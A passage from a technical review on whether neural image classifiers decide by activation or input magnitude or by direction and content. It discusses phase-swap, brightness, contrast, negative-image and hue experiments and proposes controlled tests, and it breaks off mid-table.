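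| Change to the hidden units | Range with almost no loss of accuracy, ReLU | Range with almost no loss of accuracy, absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a factor | 10% to 200% | 10% to 200% |
| Cap at a share of the maximum | 50% and above | 50% and above |
| Shift by a share of the unit's range | −3% to +2% | −1% to +1% |

Multiplying every unit by the same factor multiplies the feature norm by that factor. The feature norm could therefore vary twentyfold while accuracy stayed at about 98% for the ReLU network and 99% for the other. But shifts of a few percent lowered accuracy.

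Oursland concludes that the units measure distances to learned boundaries, and that the strength of their activation matters little. He suggests that softmax may explain the tolerance to scaling, but softmax cancels only a constant added to all logits, not a factor that multiplies them. The logit formula is enough to explain the tolerance, because both nonlinear functions preserve a positive factor. Scaling therefore multiplies everything in the logits except the output biases, and the largest logit usually remains the largest. The experiment confirms that the output biases are small, but its result would have been much the same whether the units measured distance or strength.

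The shifts change the direction of h. They have the same effect as new biases in the hidden layer, and because they move all units the same way, many small changes can add up in a logit. Changing an image's brightness by adding a constant to every pixel also shifts the weighted sums, by an amount that depends on each unit's weights. But Oursland didn't alter the images, and he measured accuracy on the training set of a single small task. He also acknowledges that he can't rule out the strength interpretation, because it has no agreed definition.

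### Swapping magnitudes between two images

In the Fourier transform of a picture, each wave has a strength, or magnitude, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. In 1981 Oppenheim and Lim combined the magnitudes from one picture with the phases from another, and the result looked like the picture that had supplied the phases. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* performs a similar swap inside trained classifiers. For images A and B from different classes, it replaces the activations at one layer with

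h̃ = |h_A| φ(h_B)

where |h_A| is the size of each of A's activations and φ(h_B) is the phase of B's activation at the same place. For a complex number the phase is an angle, and for an ordinary number it is just the sign. If A's activations are 3, −1 and 2, and B's are −0.5, −4 and 1, the combination is −3, −1 and 2. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and the experiment records whether it predicts A's class or B's.

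The four networks were PRISM2D, whose activations are complex numbers; GFNet, which filters its activations using the Fourier transform; the transformer ViT-B/16; and ResNet-50. All four chose among the same 100 ImageNet classes, so random guessing would be right 1% of the time. Without any swap, PRISM2D and GFNet were about 78% accurate, and ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 about 93%. The test used 2,488 pairs of images, with both possible combinations made from each pair.

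| Network | What came from image B | Predictions of B's class at the last block | Where the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Signs | 91% | First block |
| ResNet-50 | Signs before the ReLU | 88% | Last few blocks |
| PRISM2D | Complex phases | 76% | Early and middle layers |
| GFNet | Signs | 75% | Early and middle layers |

In PRISM2D, the share of predictions that matched A, the source of the magnitudes, fell below 1%. In ResNet-50, the swap has to come before the ReLU, which leaves no negative activations and so no signs to exchange. Swapping Fourier phases in the raw pixels changed only about 14% of predictions, so the effect depends on processing inside the network.

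Another control keeps A's magnitudes but takes the phases from a third image, C. If the phases determine the class, the prediction should change from B to C. In PRISM2D, 76.4% of predictions matched C at layer 2 and 84.3% at layer 9, and at most 2.7% still matched B. In GFNet, 74.5% matched C, but 12.0% still matched B. The 12.0% is hard to explain because the edited activations no longer contain anything from B.

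The swap gives B a considerable advantage. If the signs of A and B are unrelated, the combined vector is nearly perpendicular to h_A, because positive and negative products cancel in the dot product. Its cosine with h_B equals the cosine between the two lists of magnitudes, which is high because magnitudes are never negative. For independent, normally distributed activations this cosine would be 2/π, or about 0.64, and the measured values were 0.7 to 0.8. The combined vector therefore points much more towards B than towards A, so a classifier that responds to direction is likely to choose B. The paper acknowledges the high cosine but argues that the changed predictions are what count.

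The averaging test from the first section avoids this problem because it keeps each image's own phases or signs and averages only the magnitudes over a batch. With averaged magnitudes, accuracy was near 78% for PRISM2D and GFNet and above 90% for ViT. Randomising the phases instead reduced accuracy to about 2%. In ResNet-50, averaging the magnitudes reduced accuracy to near chance, because only magnitudes remain after the ReLU.

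These magnitudes belong to individual activations, and each image has thousands of them. The feature norm is one number computed from all of them, but some of the results apply to it too. Changing signs or phases doesn't change a vector's length, so the combined vector has exactly A's norm, but the prediction usually matches B. After averaging, all images in a batch have the same norm at that layer, yet three of the four networks stay about as accurate, so those three don't need differences in feature norm there to recognise objects. This is unsurprising near the output, because all three normalise their activations before computing the logits. ResNet-50's failure doesn't show that it needs the norm, because averaging also erased the pattern of strong and weak channels.

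According to the paper's introduction, setting every magnitude to 1 also reduced accuracy to chance. The introduction describes this edit as destroying phase, although it leaves the phases intact. If the result is right, the networks need a realistic pattern of magnitudes, though not necessarily the image's own.

The test doesn't rule out an influence of image brightness either. In a network with biases, brightening a photograph can change the signs of activations, which could change the prediction. But one result for ResNet-50 counts against brightness. Swapping only each channel's average over all positions had no effect until the last few blocks, and changed the predicted class 93% of the time when done just before the network's own averaging step. As with the swaps of Nuriel and colleagues, a channel's average should reflect brightness mainly in early layers and content in late ones.

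### Where a large feature norm comes from

In a network without biases or per-image normalisation, scaling the image scales its features equally, so the feature norm splits into two factors:

‖h(x)‖ = ‖x‖ × ‖h(x/‖x‖)‖

In a network without biases, the feature norm is the product of the input norm and the feature norm the same image would have if its input norm were 1. The second factor measures how well the image's pattern matches the learned filters. An image with twice the input norm of another but a third of the match has two thirds of the other's feature norm. In networks with biases this holds only approximately, but a large feature norm can still come from a bright, high-contrast image, a good match, or both.

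Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupled Networks*, trained a convolutional network with only two features before the logits so that they could plot every image as a point. Each class spread out from the origin in its own direction. They concluded that the angle of a feature vector represents differences in meaning, while its length represents variation within a class, with longer vectors meaning more confident predictions. This view is influential, but it reveals little about what the late layers do with magnitude, because much of it follows from the logit formula. A linear output layer with small biases can separate classes only by direction, so training has to give each class its own direction, and length is free to vary within the class.

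Liu and colleagues then replaced the usual weighted sum with the product of one function of length and another of angle. One version ignores the length of the incoming patch. They warn that it may overreact to faint patches, since a patch with hardly any signal produces the maximum output if its direction matches the filter's. Another version multiplies by min(‖x‖, ρ)/ρ, where x is the patch. This reduces the response to faint patches but ignores differences in length above ρ. In the first layer, x is a piece of the image, so its length measures brightness and contrast. In later layers, its length also reflects how well earlier filters matched their inputs.

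*Angular Visual Hardness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) builds on the same idea. It scores how hard an image is by the angle between its feature vector and the weights of the correct class, divided by the sum of its angles to all classes. The score levelled off early in training, while the loss kept falling. This would make sense if later training mostly lengthened the vectors and made the network more confident, without changing their directions much.

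Thorat and colleagues provide some evidence on the source of the norm. They measured feature norms in two feedforward networks and compared them with how quickly their recurrent network settled on the right class for the same images. The recurrent network settled sooner on images with larger feature norms. (One sentence in the appendix reverses this relationship, but the figure caption and main text both support it.) An untrained network showed no such relationship. Untrained networks also tend to respond more strongly to stronger inputs, so input norm alone would probably have produced some relationship there too. A match with learned features is the better explanation, although Thorat and colleagues didn't measure the norms of the images.

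More recent work offers a reason why familiar images should have large feature norms. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied networks trained without labels. Training makes the feature vectors of two altered copies of an image point in similar directions, and the loss depends only on cosines. For a feature vector z at an angle φ to its partner, the gradient of the cosine has length

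sin φ / ‖z‖

and is perpendicular to z. A perpendicular step always makes a vector longer, by Pythagoras's theorem. For example, a step of length 1 turns a vector of length 3 into one of length √10, or about 3.16. Features that occur often in the training data receive more of these steps and should grow longest. This is exact only if each feature vector moves freely, whereas in a real network all the vectors share the same weights. In a small simulation with classes of unequal size, the common classes did end up with larger norms.

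Draganov and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 512 epochs. Feature norms were slightly smaller on new CIFAR-10 images than on the training images, and much smaller on CIFAR-100. When they trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the CIFAR-10 images had the smaller feature norms. Switching the training set changed which images were familiar but not their input norms, so input norms can't explain the reversal. Scott and colleagues (2021) and Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) had already proposed the feature norm as a measure of certainty, partly because unfamiliar inputs tend to have smaller norms.

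These networks were trained without labels, and nothing in their training rewarded them for using the norm. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tests how much the norm reveals about concepts in language models by training simple classifiers on the norm alone. These classifiers stayed near chance, while linear classifiers did almost as well on activations rescaled to length 1 as on the originals. This held even for the Gemma models, whose norms varied much more than those of the other models. The experiment would be easy to repeat on image classifiers, where the results might differ.

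### Dividing features by their length

A feature norm can also be large because an image contains more of the same thing. In a study of neurons grown from the cells of Parkinson's patients and healthy people, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, wanted features that didn't depend on how densely the cells were packed. Their network averages each channel over all positions. If d is the density and g(b) is the response to cells in biological state b, they assume that the averaged features are v = d g(b). Dividing by the length then cancels the density:

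v/‖v‖ = d g(b) / (d ‖g(b)‖) = g(b)/‖g(b)‖

The assumption is plausible for sparse cells, since twice as many cells should activate a filter at twice as many places. It is less plausible when cells overlap or the background also activates the filters. If the background adds a constant vector, dividing by the length no longer removes the effect of density, because the direction of v changes as cells replace background.

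Park and colleagues tested the method indirectly, by using the features to predict how many cells in an image were dying. Dividing the features by their length improved these predictions, even for networks trained without this step, although only some of the improvements for those networks were statistically significant. Park and colleagues conclude that the normalisation suppresses the effect of density. They didn't run the more direct test of whether density could still be predicted from the normalised features.

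The feature norm here probably has little to do with the input norm. Park and colleagues normalised each colour channel of each image by its own mean and standard deviation before giving the image to the network, except in channels with almost no contrast. Images without such channels therefore had equal input norms, but their feature norms could still vary with the number of cells.

### Brightness in the logits

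Reconstructions of images from logits suggest that late layers keep some information about brightness. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to reconstruct a 64 by 64 pixel photograph from a classifier's logits alone. The reconstructions preserved colour, texture and much of the background. They were closest to the originals when the classifier was a robust ResNet-152, one trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to its input.

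Teterwak and colleagues then altered the logits before reconstructing the image. For the robust network, multiplying all logits by a factor between about 0.5 and 2 changed the picture's contrast and sharpness and almost nothing else. Adding a constant to all logits had a similar effect but also changed shapes slightly, and in one hockey scene three players merged into one. For the standard ResNet-152, both edits affected brightness less, but scaling slightly changed the content, such as the shape of a coral reef. They conclude that the robust network represents content by the direction of the logit vector, while the standard network uses both direction and scale. This conclusion depends partly on the network that reconstructs the images, which may have its own response to logits unlike those it trained on.

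Teterwak and colleagues ran a more direct test without reconstructions. They multiplied an image's pixel values by a brightness factor, computed the new logits, and found the constant that best restored the original logits when added to the new ones. For the robust network, this constant rose steadily with brightness, so brighter images had lower logits on average. For the standard network, it rose and then fell, and the relationship was much weaker.

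They also looked for the best multiplier instead of a constant. If the logits scaled in proportion to the image's magnitude, doubling the pixel values would double the logits, and the best multiplier would be one half. In the robust network, slightly brightening an image raised the multiplier above 1, meaning the logits became smaller. In the standard network, the multiplier was highest for the unaltered image. Neither network's logits scaled in proportion to brightness, which is unsurprising in networks with biases.

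The clearest trace of brightness was therefore the constant shift in the robust network's logits. Adding a constant to every logit multiplies softmax's numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the constant cancels. The shift can indicate how bright a photograph was, but it doesn't affect the predicted class or its probability.

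## What trained classifiers do when brightness, contrast or colour changes

Making a photograph much darker rarely changes a current model's answer, though it often should if magnitude decided the class. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. Nine models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters each, averaged about 88% correct on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Darkening the pictures to a brightness factor of 0.1 lowered that average by only 1.6 percentage points.

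If the brightness factor multiplies the pixel values, as it does in most image software, the raw norm falls to a tenth of its original value. Removing the pictures lowered the models' scores by 46.7 points, so they weren't guessing from the wording of the questions alone. The darkened pictures still contained nearly all the information the models needed to answer.

A small average drop can hide many changes that cancel out, so Saxena and colleagues also counted the questions that went from right to wrong. After the strongest darkening this happened on 2.5% to 6.6% of questions, depending on the model. (One appendix table gives the three Qwen models an average drop of 3.99 points. That conflicts with the count, in which only 3.1% of their answers went from right to wrong.)

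Several edits that leave the raw norm alone did more damage.

| Edit | Raw norm | Accuracy lost on MMBench, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Darken to a factor of 0.1 | Falls to about a tenth | 1.6 |
| Swap the colour channels | Unchanged | 3.2 |
| Mirror left to right | Unchanged | 6.9 |
| Turn upside down by mirroring | Unchanged | 10.3 |

Mirroring only rearranges the pixels. Some of the drop in accuracy may occur because mirroring can change the right answer to a question about left and right. Even so, the arrangement of the pixels clearly affects these models far more than their overall magnitude does.

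Saxena and colleagues suggest that darkening does little harm because it preserves the spatial relationships within each patch of the image. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) also describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, and presumes that their huge training sets already contain corrupted pictures. However, according to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Ramos and colleagues found that visual features contain traces of how a picture was taken and processed, and that these traces can dominate predictions about its content. They could include brightness, but they could also come from the camera or compression.

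### Brightness and contrast in ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark for older classifiers. The benchmark applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. In its public code, the brightness corruption lightens each pixel by a fixed amount while keeping its hue, and the contrast corruption moves each pixel towards the photograph's average.

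These edits have very different effects on the norm. The table shows these effects for the toy image from the first section, which has pixels 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, using a dataset mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.25.

| Edit | Mean | Variance | Raw squared norm | Standardised squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 3.20 |
| Add 0.2 to every pixel | 0.7 | 0.05 | 2.16 | 5.76 |
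| Reduce contrast to 10% | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1.002 | 0.032 |
| Multiply every pixel by 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.012 | 12.99 |

Reducing the contrast to 10% lowers the raw norm by only 9% but the standardised norm by 90%. A contrast experiment therefore strongly tests whether a classifier depends on the standardised norm, but barely tests whether it depends on the raw norm.

ImageNet-C reports errors relative to AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Hendrycks and Dietterich score a network on each corruption by adding up its error rates at the five levels, dividing by the same sum for AlexNet and multiplying by 100. A score of 57 means the network made 57% as many errors as AlexNet, not that its error rate was 57%. The second column below gives the same comparison for unaltered photographs.

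| Network | Unaltered photographs | Brightness | Contrast | Average of all 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 63 | 68 | 80 | 88.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 59 | 61 | 74 | 81.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 69 | 69 | 78 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 55 | 57 | 71 | 76.7 |

As in the tests by Nuriel and colleagues, all four networks had their best score on brightness, where they kept nearly all of their advantage over AlexNet. They lost more of it on contrast. The scores don't measure how many errors a corruption added, because AlexNet also makes more errors on corrupted pictures.

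### People and networks at low contrast

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with three ImageNet networks on twelve kinds of distortion. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 categories. To reduce the contrast to a fraction c, the experimenters replaced each pixel x with

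cx + (1 − c)/2

Subtracting ½ from the result gives c(x − ½), so if we measure each pixel from mid-grey instead of black, the edit is a pure radial rescaling.

People did slightly better than the networks at low contrast, but their advantage was much larger for noisy, blurred and rotated pictures. An earlier version of the study, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues' *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), reports that people, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet were 91–94% accurate at full contrast, and AlexNet 84%. At low contrast, people outperformed AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but not VGG-16. At 1% contrast, people, AlexNet and GoogLeNet were at the chance level of 6.25%, while VGG-16 still classified 17.5% of the pictures correctly.

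The networks resembled people less in their errors than in their accuracy. As the contrast fell, each network chose a few categories more and more often, while people continued to use all 16. As c approaches zero, every picture approaches the same uniform grey, so a network's predictions converge on one class, just as they do for darkened photographs. This is a simpler explanation than a norm cue, which would require the networks to have learned that faint pictures usually show a certain object.

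The categories that the networks favoured help to distinguish the two explanations. All three networks were trained on ImageNet, so they should favour similar categories if they had learned which classes have low norms. Geirhos and colleagues found that the favoured categories usually differed between networks and between distortions. These biases also didn't match the category frequencies in the training data, so the networks weren't falling back on the best constant guess described earlier.

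### Why accuracy can fall without a norm cue

Reducing contrast destroys detail because most image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. At 1% contrast, the values lie between about 126 and 129, which leaves at most four shades of grey. A cat's whiskers may then have the same shade as the wall behind them, and multiplying the pixel values back up can't recover the difference.

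File compression also lowers accuracy. The 2017 experiments used JPEG files, which discard faint detail to save space. When Geirhos and colleagues repeated the contrast experiment with PNG files, which keep that detail, the networks did better on average, and people improved by 2.68 percentage points. Compression hardly changes a picture's norm, so magnitude did not cause this part of the loss.

Low-contrast pictures are also unfamiliar, since nearly all ImageNet photographs have full contrast. Features that work well on ordinary pictures may separate the classes less clearly on faint ones. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* describes a finding of this kind by Bao and colleagues on CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. As common corruptions became more severe, CLIP's features varied less both within and between classes. A classifier using such features could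 easily make more mistakes even if a small norm did not favour any particular class.

For these reasons, a drop in accuracy is weak evidence that a network uses the norm to choose a class. Stable accuracy is more informative. If a rule used only the raw norm, reducing every norm to a tenth would put nearly all the pictures in the range of the lowest-norm class, and accuracy would collapse. The vision-language models lost only 1.6 points, so the raw norm can't determine most of their answers.

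### Negative images

A photographic negative changes a picture drastically without removing any detail. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, replaced each pixel x with 1 − x, so that black becomes white and white becomes black. Measured from mid-grey, the new pixel is

(1 − x) − ½ = −(x − ½)

Taking the negative of a picture changes the sign of every coordinate, so the vector points in the opposite direction but keeps the same length. A classifier that depended only on this length would always give a picture and its negative the same class.

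Hosseini and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on ordinary pictures and tested them on both ordinary pictures and their negatives. The pictures included traffic signs from a German benchmark with 43 classes.

| Classifier and test pictures | Ordinary | Negative | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, MNIST digits | 99.21% | 34.65% | About 10% |
| Deepest network, CIFAR-10 photographs | 84.01% | 47.88% | 10% |
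| Network, colour traffic signs | 98.54% | 12.66% | 3.76% |
| Network, grey traffic signs | 98.12% | 12.29% | 3.76% |
| Ten people, colour traffic signs | 98.48% | 97.31% | 3.76% |

In the paper's final results, accuracy on negative images was almost five times chance for CIFAR-10 photographs and more than three times chance even for traffic signs. These results don't support the claim in the paper's first version, *Deep Neural Networks Do Not Recognize Negative Images* (2017), that accuracy drops to the level of random classification.

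The drop is still large enough to show that the networks were responding to the direction of the vector, and that its norm, measured from mid-grey, was not the main basis of their predictions. On colour traffic signs, at least 86% of the pictures must have gone from a right answer to a wrong one, although this norm did not change. On CIFAR-10, at least 36% must have done so.

Inversion can change other norms, however. The raw squared norm of a negative is n((1 − m)² + v), where m is the original mean and v the variance. If ink covers a tenth of a black-and-white digit, inverting it triples the raw norm. The MNIST result therefore doesn't separate the effect of direction from that of raw magnitude. CIFAR-10 is a cleaner test. Its average pixel is close to mid-grey, so inversion changes the raw and standardised norms of a typical photograph much less.

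Direction in this sense is also different from semantic content. People recognised the negative signs almost perfectly, so the content was still there, but the networks depended on which parts were light and which were dark. An edge filter whose weights add up to zero shows why. If its weighted sum is 3 on the original picture, it is −3 on the negative, and after a ReLU the unit outputs zero even though the edge is in the same place. Evidence that magnitude doesn't control a network's predictions therefore doesn't by itself show that the network recognises objects as people do.

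Hosseini and colleagues also found that networks tended to do worse on negatives as they trained for longer. If the networks had come to rely more on the norm from mid-grey, their answers to a picture and its negative should have become more alike. But deeper networks on CIFAR-10 did better on both ordinary pictures and negatives. The shallowest classified 38.55% of the negatives correctly, and the deepest classified 47.88%.

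Larger modern models are less sensitive to inversion, but it still affects them considerably. Saxena and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on MMBench by 10.1 points, to about 78%. Some of those questions may be about colour, in which case inverting the image also changes the right answer. Inversion lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-style questions that models can often answer without detailed information from the picture.

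### Hue and saturation

The HSV colour system describes each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (how vivid the colour is) and value (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers). Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, changed hue and saturation but kept value fixed. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, they drew one random shift in hue and one in saturation, applied them to every pixel and checked whether the network's prediction changed. If it didn't, they drew again, up to 1,000 times, allowing gradually larger changes in saturation.

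The accuracy of a VGG-16 network fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. That is a worst case, because the network fails on a photograph if any one of 1,000 attempts fools it. The first attempt, which changes only the hue, fooled it on just over 14% of the photographs, and that figure is a better guide to what an arbitrary change of colour does.

Keeping the HSV value fixed doesn't keep the norm fixed. A pure red pixel is (1, 0, 0) in RGB and has norm 1. Shifting its hue to yellow gives (1, 1, 0), with norm 1.41, and removing its saturation gives white, (1, 1, 1), with norm 1.73. All three have an HSV value of 1. The experiment changed colour and norm together, so its results can't separate their effects.

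One particular hue shift changes an image's colours but leaves its raw norm exactly the same. It moves every hue a third of the way around the colour wheel, turning red into green, green into blue and blue into red, which only exchanges the three colour channels. The channel swap that lowered vision-language models' MMBench scores by 3.2 points is an edit of this type, and it lowered them twice as much as the strongest darkening did.

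### Training on altered pictures

Developers often alter training images at random but keep the labels the same, a method called data augmentation. If they vary the brightness, a network whose answers change with brightness makes more errors during training, so training pushes it to ignore brightness.

Augmentation also makes the norm less informative, because multiplying a picture by a random factor adds a random amount to the logarithm of its norm. In the earlier example, the class means were one standard deviation apart and norm-only accuracy was 69.1%. Suppose the same distributions describe the logarithm of the norm, and the random additions are also normal, with twice the standard deviation of each class. The class means are then only 0.45 standard deviations apart, and norm-only accuracy falls to 58.8%. The content is as informative as before, except for any detail that the alteration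 destroys.

Hosseini and Poovendran retrained VGG-16 on photographs with random shifts in hue and saturation. Its accuracy under the 1,000-attempt search rose from 5.7% to 69.1%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 93.6% to 89.9%. In the 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained on low-contrast pictures outperformed people on such pictures. Low-contrast pictures therefore contain enough information for recognition over much of the tested range, and the original networks' weakness came at least partly from their training.

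Training on altered images usually helps only with the alterations in the training set. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on eight kinds of picture at once, including low-contrast ones, but left out one type of noise. These networks did well on everything they had trained on but reached only 11–14% accuracy on the missing noise, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it. In the study of negative images, adding shifted and mirrored digits to the MNIST training set even lowered accuracy on negatives, from 34.65% to 12.38%. Good performance on dark pictures after brightness augmentation therefore reflects that network's training, and a network trained without the augmentation may behave differently.

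Another option is to even out the contrast before the picture reaches the network. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjusted contrast separately in each region of a picture, then trained a ResNet-50 for five more epochs on the adjusted photographs. Its average ImageNet-C score improved from 76.7 to 74.5, and its error on ordinary photographs fell slightly, from 23.87% to 23.55%. The network could evidently classify photographs without much of their original variation in contrast.

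## How to test whether magnitude or content decides

To test whether a classifier relies on magnitude or content, researchers can build images whose magnitude is typical of one class and whose content belongs to another, then check which class the classifier predicts. This is more direct than measuring errors on dark or faint images, because darkening or fading an image also destroys detail and makes the input unfamiliar. No known study has run this test on the input norm, but most of its parts have precedents.

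The test starts by writing each image vector x as a length times a direction:

x = r u, where r = ‖x‖ and u = x/‖x‖

The direction u keeps the picture's content and everything else that radial rescaling leaves unchanged, such as colour balance and the ratio of contrast to brightness.

### Giving one class the norms of another

An experimenter can cross the two parts as follows:

1. Decide whether to work with raw or standardised pixels. Measure and rescale the norm in the same version.
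2. Pick two classes, A and B, whose norms clearly differ, and measure the norms of many images of each.
3. Select images of class A that the network classifies correctly and whose norms are more common in A than in B.
4. For each image, draw a norm r_B at random from the images of B, skipping values that are more common in A. Replace r u with r_B u.
5. Record whether the network now predicts A, B or another class.
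6. Exchange A and B, then repeat for many pairs of classes.

A classifier that chose between A and B by norm alone would change its prediction to B for every image, while one that ignored the norm would not change any predictions.

In an invented example, an experimenter rescales 1,000 images that the network assigns to class A so that they match class B's norm. Afterwards, 870 stay with A, 40 move to B and 90 go elsewhere. Any rescaling can push an ambiguous picture into a similar class, so the 40 alone don't show that B's norm attracts predictions. If 35 images also move to B in a control that applies the same amount of rescaling without aiming at B's norm, the experimenter can attribute only the difference, 5 in 1,000, to B's norm.

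Even those 5 could be due to chance. If no image moved in both the test and the control, the standard error of the difference is about √(40 + 35) ≈ 8.7 images. If 30 images moved in both, it is about √(10 + 5) ≈ 3.9. A difference of 5 is not statistically significant in either case.

*The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* uses the same three-way count in its version of the Oppenheim–Lim test. Its pairing method is easy to copy. The paper shuffles the validation images with a fixed seed, takes them two at a time and keeps the pairs with different labels. The count of predictions that match neither class is worth reporting because a high value suggests that the edit has produced something unnatural. After one of the paper's swaps at the first block of ResNet-50, 48% of predictions matched neither class, which the paper attributes to activations unlike those of real images.

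### Matching the control

If the test multiplies an image's norm by s = r_B/r, the simplest control divides it by s, since multiplying by s again would give the same norm as the test. For example, if A's norms are around 20 and B's around 25, the test takes an image from 20 to 25 and the control takes it from 20 to 16. Both edits change the logarithm of the norm by the same amount, but only the test ends at a norm typical of B.

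Subtracting the control is valid only if, in a network that ignored B's typical norm, both edits would move equally many images to B. This can fail in several ways:

- Brightening can clip pixels, and dimming can merge neighbouring shades, so one edit may destroy more detail than the other.
- A norm of 16 may be much rarer in the training data than a norm of 25, which makes the control images less familiar.
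- B may be the network's default answer for nearly empty images, so dimming alone would move images to B. Running a blank image through the network reveals the default.

Swapping A and B helps with all three. In the swapped run, the test dims the images and the control brightens them, so averaging the two runs should roughly cancel any difference between brightening and dimming that is unrelated to class norms.

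Another control applies the same factor to different images. It multiplies images of A with a norm of 16 by 1.25, so they end at 20, which is typical of A. This control is weaker if these images differ in content from the ones in the test, as they may. For example, dim photographs of dogs may mostly be taken indoors. If both controls give similar counts, the subtraction is more credible.

Grabska-Barwińska faced a similar problem when testing saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter most to a network's decision. She removed pixels in the order given by a map until the predicted class changed, and recorded the share of the norm removed:

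e = 1 − ‖x_s‖/‖x‖

where x_s is the image after the removal. Removing pixels confuses networks wherever the pixels are, so she subtracted the value of e from a control map. The control map came from the same method applied to a different image, so it had similar statistics but no connection to the picture under test. A control for the norm needs the same property: everything about the edit should match except its relation to B.

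### Keeping the norm and removing the content

The opposite test shuffles the positions of an image's pixels, which destroys the content but keeps the norm. If the pipeline standardises each colour channel with its own mean and standard deviation, the values must stay within their channels, because moving them between channels preserves the raw norm but usually changes the standardised one.

If the norm alone decided the class, shuffling would leave every prediction unchanged, so accuracy near chance rules that out. The norm could still have a smaller influence, because shuffled photographs look like noise and the network may put nearly all of them in one class. The experimenter can check this by rescaling the shuffled images over the usual range of norms and seeing whether the predicted class ever changes.

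Accuracy above chance is harder to interpret, because shuffling preserves brightness, contrast and average colour as well as the norm. If the accuracy is also higher than norm-only accuracy, the network must be using some of these other statistics.

The most similar published test is by Belrose and colleagues, who draw each pixel independently from the distribution of values at that position in the class. This preserves the class's average layout, such as a bright upper half. A network that does well on these images but performs at chance on shuffled ones is probably using the layout, not the norm.

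The experimenter can also shuffle pixels gradually, first within blocks of 2 by 2, then 4 by 4, then 8 by 8, up to the whole picture. Every version has the same norm, so any difference in accuracy between them comes from the arrangement of the pixels.

### Varying brightness and contrast separately

Radial rescaling changes brightness and contrast together. To separate them, let m be the image's mean and v its variance, and replace each pixel x with

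x′ = m′ + c(x − m)

The new mean is m′ and the new variance is c²v. The norm stays the same if

m′² + c²v = m² + v

so an experimenter can brighten a picture and lower its contrast by just enough to keep the norm fixed. The table applies this to the toy image from the first section, with pixels 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a dataset mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. None of the edits clips a pixel.

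| Edit | Mean | Variance | Raw squared norm | Standardised squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.0500 | 1.20 | 3.20 |
| Brighter only | 0.60 | 0.0500 | 1.64 | 3.84 |
| More contrast only | 0.50 | 0.0975 | 1.39 | 6.24 |
| Brighter, less contrast | 0.52 | 0.0296 | 1.20 | 1.92 |
| Darker, more contrast | 0.45 | 0.0975 | 1.20 | 6.40 |

The last two rows are the most useful. If predictions change as much between them as they do when the raw norm changes, the network is responding to brightness or contrast, and the raw norm is only a by-product. But the standardised squared norm more than triples between these rows, so testing the standardised norm requires a separate set of edits.

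### Dividing the variance of a logit difference

If we only count how often the predicted class changes, we miss influences too small to change it. We can measure these with g, the logit of A minus the logit of B. This is a better measure than a single logit because it excludes any shift that all logits share. Teterwak and colleagues linked such a shift to brightness, but it also increased with sharpness, so it doesn't identify brightness as the cause.

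The experimenter computes g for every combination of a set of directions and a set of norms. Each value splits into four parts:

g_ij = ḡ + d_i + l_j + e_ij

Here ḡ is the overall average, d_i is how far the average for direction i lies from it, and l_j is the same for norm j. The remainder e_ij is the interaction, which is large when the effect of length depends on the picture. The variances then add up:

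Var(g) = Var(d) + Var(l) + Var(e)

This division is exact because every direction appears once with every norm. In natural photographs, direction and norm are correlated. For example, if snow scenes are bright and contain huskies, no calculation on the original pictures can separate the variance due to brightness from the variance due to the dogs.

### Why sensitive logits don't prove control of the class

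In a homogeneous network, g = r h(u), where h(u) is the logit difference when the norm is 1. With directions and norms fully crossed, the three shares of the variance are

- direction: E[r]² Var(h)
- length: E[h]² Var(r)
- interaction: Var(r) Var(h)

If two pictures have h equal to 3.0 and 3.2, and each is scaled to norms of 1 and 2, the four logit differences are 3.0, 6.0, 3.2 and 6.4. Length accounts for 99% of their variance, direction for 0.9% and the interaction for 0.1%. But all four values are positive, so the network predicts A every time and length has no influence on the class.

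An experimenter can avoid this problem by dividing up the variance of a second variable, which is 1 when g is positive and 0 otherwise. In a homogeneous network, length and interaction then account for none of that variance.

Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the difference in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* by training classifiers with and without biases and multiplying the test images by factors as small as 0.0001. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

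| Factor | MNIST, fully connected | Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
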